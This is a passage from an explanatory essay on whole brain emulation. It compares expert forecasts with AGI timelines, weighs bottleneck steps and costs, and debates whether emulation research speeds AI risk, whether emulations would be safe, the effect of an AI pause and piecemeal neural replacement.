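| Sandberg | One researcher, with a model | A human emulation that runs in real time | 25% by 2053, 50% by 2064, 75% by 2080, if ever |
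| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 312 neuroscientists | Behaviour indistinguishable from the original's | 10% by 2075, 50% by 2125, 90% by 2200 |
| McKenzie and colleagues | 22 preservation practitioners | Reviving someone preserved by 2025 | No date; 62% that it is ever possible |
| Asimov Press | The leader of the 2025 report | A first emulation of a generic human brain | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
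| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* | The memo's author | An emulation useful during the arrival of AGI | After AGI, probably by a year or more |

Schons's forecast differs from the neuroscientists' partly because they define emulation differently. He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it wouldn't have any one person's memories or personality. It might also be a minimal emulation that can't learn, so his date of the late 2040s is not really a forecast for AGI by this route.

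None of these forecasts gives a date for piecemeal replacement. The neuroscientists' definition could include a brain replaced part by part with digital devices, but the survey had no separate question about that route.

### The competition

AI built by machine learning has improved quickly by the standards of neuroscience. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a length of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. (A later correction reduced some recent values by up to 20%.) By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the most its tasks can reliably measure.

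Long tasks with clear goals are only part of human intellectual work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

Forecasts for AGI vary widely. In July 2026, the median forecast for the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for its expert panel and 2047 for people with strong forecasting records, if AGI arrives before 2100. Under its definition, AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Some researchers doubt the current approach altogether. Yann LeCun, for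 example, doesn't think large language models can lead to human-level intelligence.

Even these slow forecasts put AGI only just late enough for emulation to compete. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is about the same as the institute's median for AGI, and the other emulation medians are later. Emulation could still come first if LeCun is right about language models and no other approach works for a long time. That would require both that AI is harder than the companies expect and that emulation goes well. Slow progress in AI makes successful emulation less likely, because emulation needs good software for tracing neurons and fitting models.

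### What a possibility argument says about dates

If engineers know how to emulate a human brain that can learn, they know one way to build an AGI. Other methods may be cheaper or quicker, so:

cost of AGI ≤ cost of emulation

date of AGI ≤ date of emulation

Emulation therefore puts an upper limit on how hard AGI can be. A sceptic who accepts that emulation would work for $100 billion can't also claim that AGI would cost $1 trillion. But the limit is only as informative as the cost estimate, and nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation needs. Nor does it set a minimum, so even if emulation would take until 2125, that is no reason to expect AGI to take that long.

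To predict when emulation will arrive, you need a schedule for whichever step will finish last, because speeding up any other step doesn't change the date. For example, if scanning will be ready in 2045 and neuroscience in 2070, having the scanner ten years early would still put emulation in 2070. The table shows how much the date depends on which step is last.

| Last step | Basis for a date | Rough result |
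|---|---|---|
| Interfaces for every neuron in a living brain | Electrode counts keep doubling every 5.2 years | 2150 |
| Recording every neuron's activity | Data rates keep growing as they have since the 1980s | 2080 to 2120 |
| Scanning a preserved brain | Mostly the amount of money spent | A few years after a working method exists |
| Understanding how neurons respond and learn | No measured trend | Unknown |

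Interfaces are the slowest of the steps that have a trend, but this step applies only to piecemeal replacement. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), which Eth wrote with two colleagues, considered whether emulation could arrive by 2063 and named tiny probes for living brains as one of the two most uncertain factors. A breakthrough in such probes would make the date of 2150 irrelevant, but we can't use a trend in electrode counts to predict when one will happen.

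An Asimov Press essay says that researchers in the 1980s could record the activity of about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. Researchers today can record a million cells 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would require 17.2 trillion, about 860,000 times as many. The rate therefore grew 20,000-fold in 40 years, or tenfold every 9.3 years. If that growth continued, the remaining increase would take 55 years. But the essay also describes the past growth as only a thousandfold, to about a million measurements a second. On those figures, reaching 17.2 trillion would take 96 years.

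Physical limits may stop the trend long before then. But researchers may not need all those recordings. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked the neuroscientists in their survey to suppose that an animal's preserved brain had been mapped in detail. The median estimate was a 40% chance that an emulation with the animal's long-term memory could be built using recordings from other members of the species, and a 62% chance using recordings from the same animal. If these estimates are right, recordings of the individual help but may not be essential, and recording might never be the last step.

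More money would speed up scanning, because twice as many microscopes can image a brain in half the time. The 2026 memo estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would need about 16,000 microscopes, $1–2 billion in components and a few thousand workers. These microscopes would have to combine the speed of one existing design with the resolution of another, which nobody has yet achieved. An AI model wrote most of the appendix behind the estimate, so it is a rough guide at best.

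The hardest part of understanding the brain well enough to emulate it is probably working out the rules of learning. The memo estimates that the necessary experiments would cost about $100 million if a million measurements are enough, and $5–10 billion if it takes a hundred million. Nobody knows which is closer. Someone could find a simple rule next year, but the work could take fifty years if the rules have many exceptions.

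Which step comes last also affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and everyone will be able to see human emulation coming. If understanding comes last, Sandberg warns that a breakthrough could come suddenly, after decades of little apparent progress. By then computers might be so cheap that a project could run thousands of emulations at once.

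### If AI comes first, emulation may follow quickly

Emulation may arrive earlier than forecast if AGI comes soon, because AI could do much of the remaining work, such as tracing neurons, designing experiments and writing the models. According to the memo, even a superintelligent AI would need about six months to produce an emulation under very favourable conditions, and more realistically over a year. Tissue takes time to absorb chemicals, laboratory neurons take months to mature, and a sensible team would emulate a mouse before destroying a human brain.

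Schons is more sceptical about AI's help. He points out that the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling living or preserved tissue. Suppose a project would take 25 years without AI, and 40% of that time goes on physical work that AI can't shorten. Even if everything else became instantaneous, the project would still take ten years. His view differs from the memo's mainly on how much of the physical work a very capable AI could run in parallel or avoid.

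On either view, an early emulation would probably result from early AGI. If AGI arrived in 2032, an emulation could follow in the 2030s or 2040s, well before Sandberg's median.

An emulation would also be expensive to run. By the memo's estimate, one would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, costing $40,000 an hour. Even if it ran at five times human speed, an hour's worth of human thinking would cost $8,000, or 40 times the rate of a professional who charges $200 an hour. Cheaper computing would eventually close that gap, but it would make other AI cheaper too. Companies would have little reason to hire an emulation unless the job required a human mind.

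### Could emulation research make AI more dangerous?

Some critics think emulation research does more harm than good, even if a finished emulation might be welcome. They believe superhuman AI would probably kill everyone if people built it before learning how to make it safe, so anything that speeds up its arrival is dangerous. Emulation research could speed it up because researchers must learn to emulate parts of a brain before they can emulate a whole one.

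If a team discovered how the cortex learns so much from so few examples, an AI company might be able to add that learning rule to its own system and ignore everything that makes people kind or cautious. An emulation would still need the wiring, the chemistry and the rest of the brain. The critics conclude that the research is harmful at every stage until it completely succeeds, and that it will probably stop short of that. The results would be hard to keep secret, because the project would need many laboratories over many years.

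The main reply is that the effect is small. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day on average, because neuroscience contributes little to current AI and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. The effect also depends on the type of research, since a wiring map is less useful to an AI company than a theory of how the wiring changes. Even the critics concede that mapping may do more good than harm.

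An average of one day doesn't fully address the critics' concern, though. A 0.1% chance of bringing AGI forward by three years also averages about a day, and they fear just such a rare, important discovery. Their argument is strongest if machine learning stalls because it lacks something that brains have, and weaker while AI companies keep making rapid progress without help from neuroscience.

### Would an emulation be safer?

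Foresight Institute describes emulation as a possible way to produce software intelligence that is aligned with people because it is based on human brains. A faithful copy of a decent person would already care about others, whereas an engineer who builds an AI from nothing has to give it that concern. The workshop's organisers thought the strategy made sense only if AGI wasn't too close, a concerted effort could speed emulation up a lot, and the effort didn't create other dangers.

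The memo's author doubts that the copy would be faithful enough. Even lost sleep or a small genetic difference can change how a person thinks, so an emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might be, in effect, drunk or insane. Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy after waking up in a computer, without a body and with unusual power. The author also thinks researchers can inspect and test a language model much more thoroughly than they could an emulated brain.

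Shortcuts would weaken the safety case further. If researchers can't measure how a group of neurons learns, they may train an artificial network to fill the gap. The result could behave like a person for half a minute, then slowly diverge as the artificial parts learned in their own way. Because it would be partly ordinary machine learning, nobody could assume that it had kept the human part's values. Schons's generic emulation has a similar problem. A friend's past behaviour is good evidence of how a faithful copy of that friend would behave, but there is no such record for a brain assembled from many people's data.

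Emulations could also be stolen. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) suggest that open research would make emulation safer if the computers that run it can be kept secure, but could make it more dangerous if they cannot. They tentatively favour openness. However, open publication would give AI companies every partial result for free, and the critics fear that these companies would use such results.

### What a pause in AI would change

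A long international ban on more advanced AI is the clearest way for emulation to come first. The memo's author considers this the best case for funding emulation research, but thinks the benefit would still be small. Suppose AI is already advanced enough to help build an emulation in T months when governments agree to a pause, and that the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. Finishing Δ months sooner makes a difference only if the pause would have collapsed during those Δ months:

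benefit = e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT) ≈ hΔe^(−hT)

Saving time makes little difference if h, the monthly risk that the pause collapses, is so low that the pause would last long enough anyway, or so high that it would collapse too soon even with the time saved. The benefit is greatest when h = 1/T, where T is the number of months the work needs. Saving Δ months then raises the chance of finishing in time by about Δ/(eT). By one estimate, spending $100 million before AGI would save about 0.3 months. If T = 12, that would raise the chance by at most 0.9 percentage points.

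The figure of twelve months depends on the pause beginning when AI can already do most of the work. A pause that began in 2026 would have to last for decades. For an even chance of lasting until 2050, its annual risk of collapse could be no more than about 3%. For the same chance of lasting until Sandberg's date of 2064, the risk would have to be below 2%, and for the neuroscientists' date of 2125, about 0.7%.

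The terms of the ban would also matter. Emulation needs clusters of thousands of AI chips and tracing software built with machine learning, so strict limits on either would delay it too. Governments might also count emulation as a kind of advanced AI and ban it as well.

### Arriving a piece at a time

Piecemeal replacement would probably be the slowest route, but it would give people much more time to get used to the result. Patients would have partly artificial brains long before a wholly digital mind existed. If the share of the brain that surgeons could replace doubled every 5.2 years, as electrode counts do, it would take about 35 years to go from 1% to 100%. Throughout that time the patients would have families, jobs and legal rights, and there would be no obvious date on which they became a new kind of being.

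Piecemeal replacement would make some safety problems easier. Nobody would have to wake up suddenly inside a computer, and relatives could notice if a new part made the patient reckless or cold. With something like Moravec's button, the surgeon could switch back to the living tissue while it was still there. However, the problem of partial results would be worse, because every successful implant would be a working model of part of a human brain, tested in daily life and sold by a company.

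A forecaster would also struggle to define when this route had produced a digital mind. The first wholly digital mind might exist before the obvious milestone, the operation that removes a patient's last living neuron. People can lose a fair amount of brain tissue and still think, so the artificial part of a patient's brain might be able to work alone once it made up 95% of the whole. If someone copied that part to a computer and ran it, a digital mind would exist while the patient was still waiting for the last few operations.
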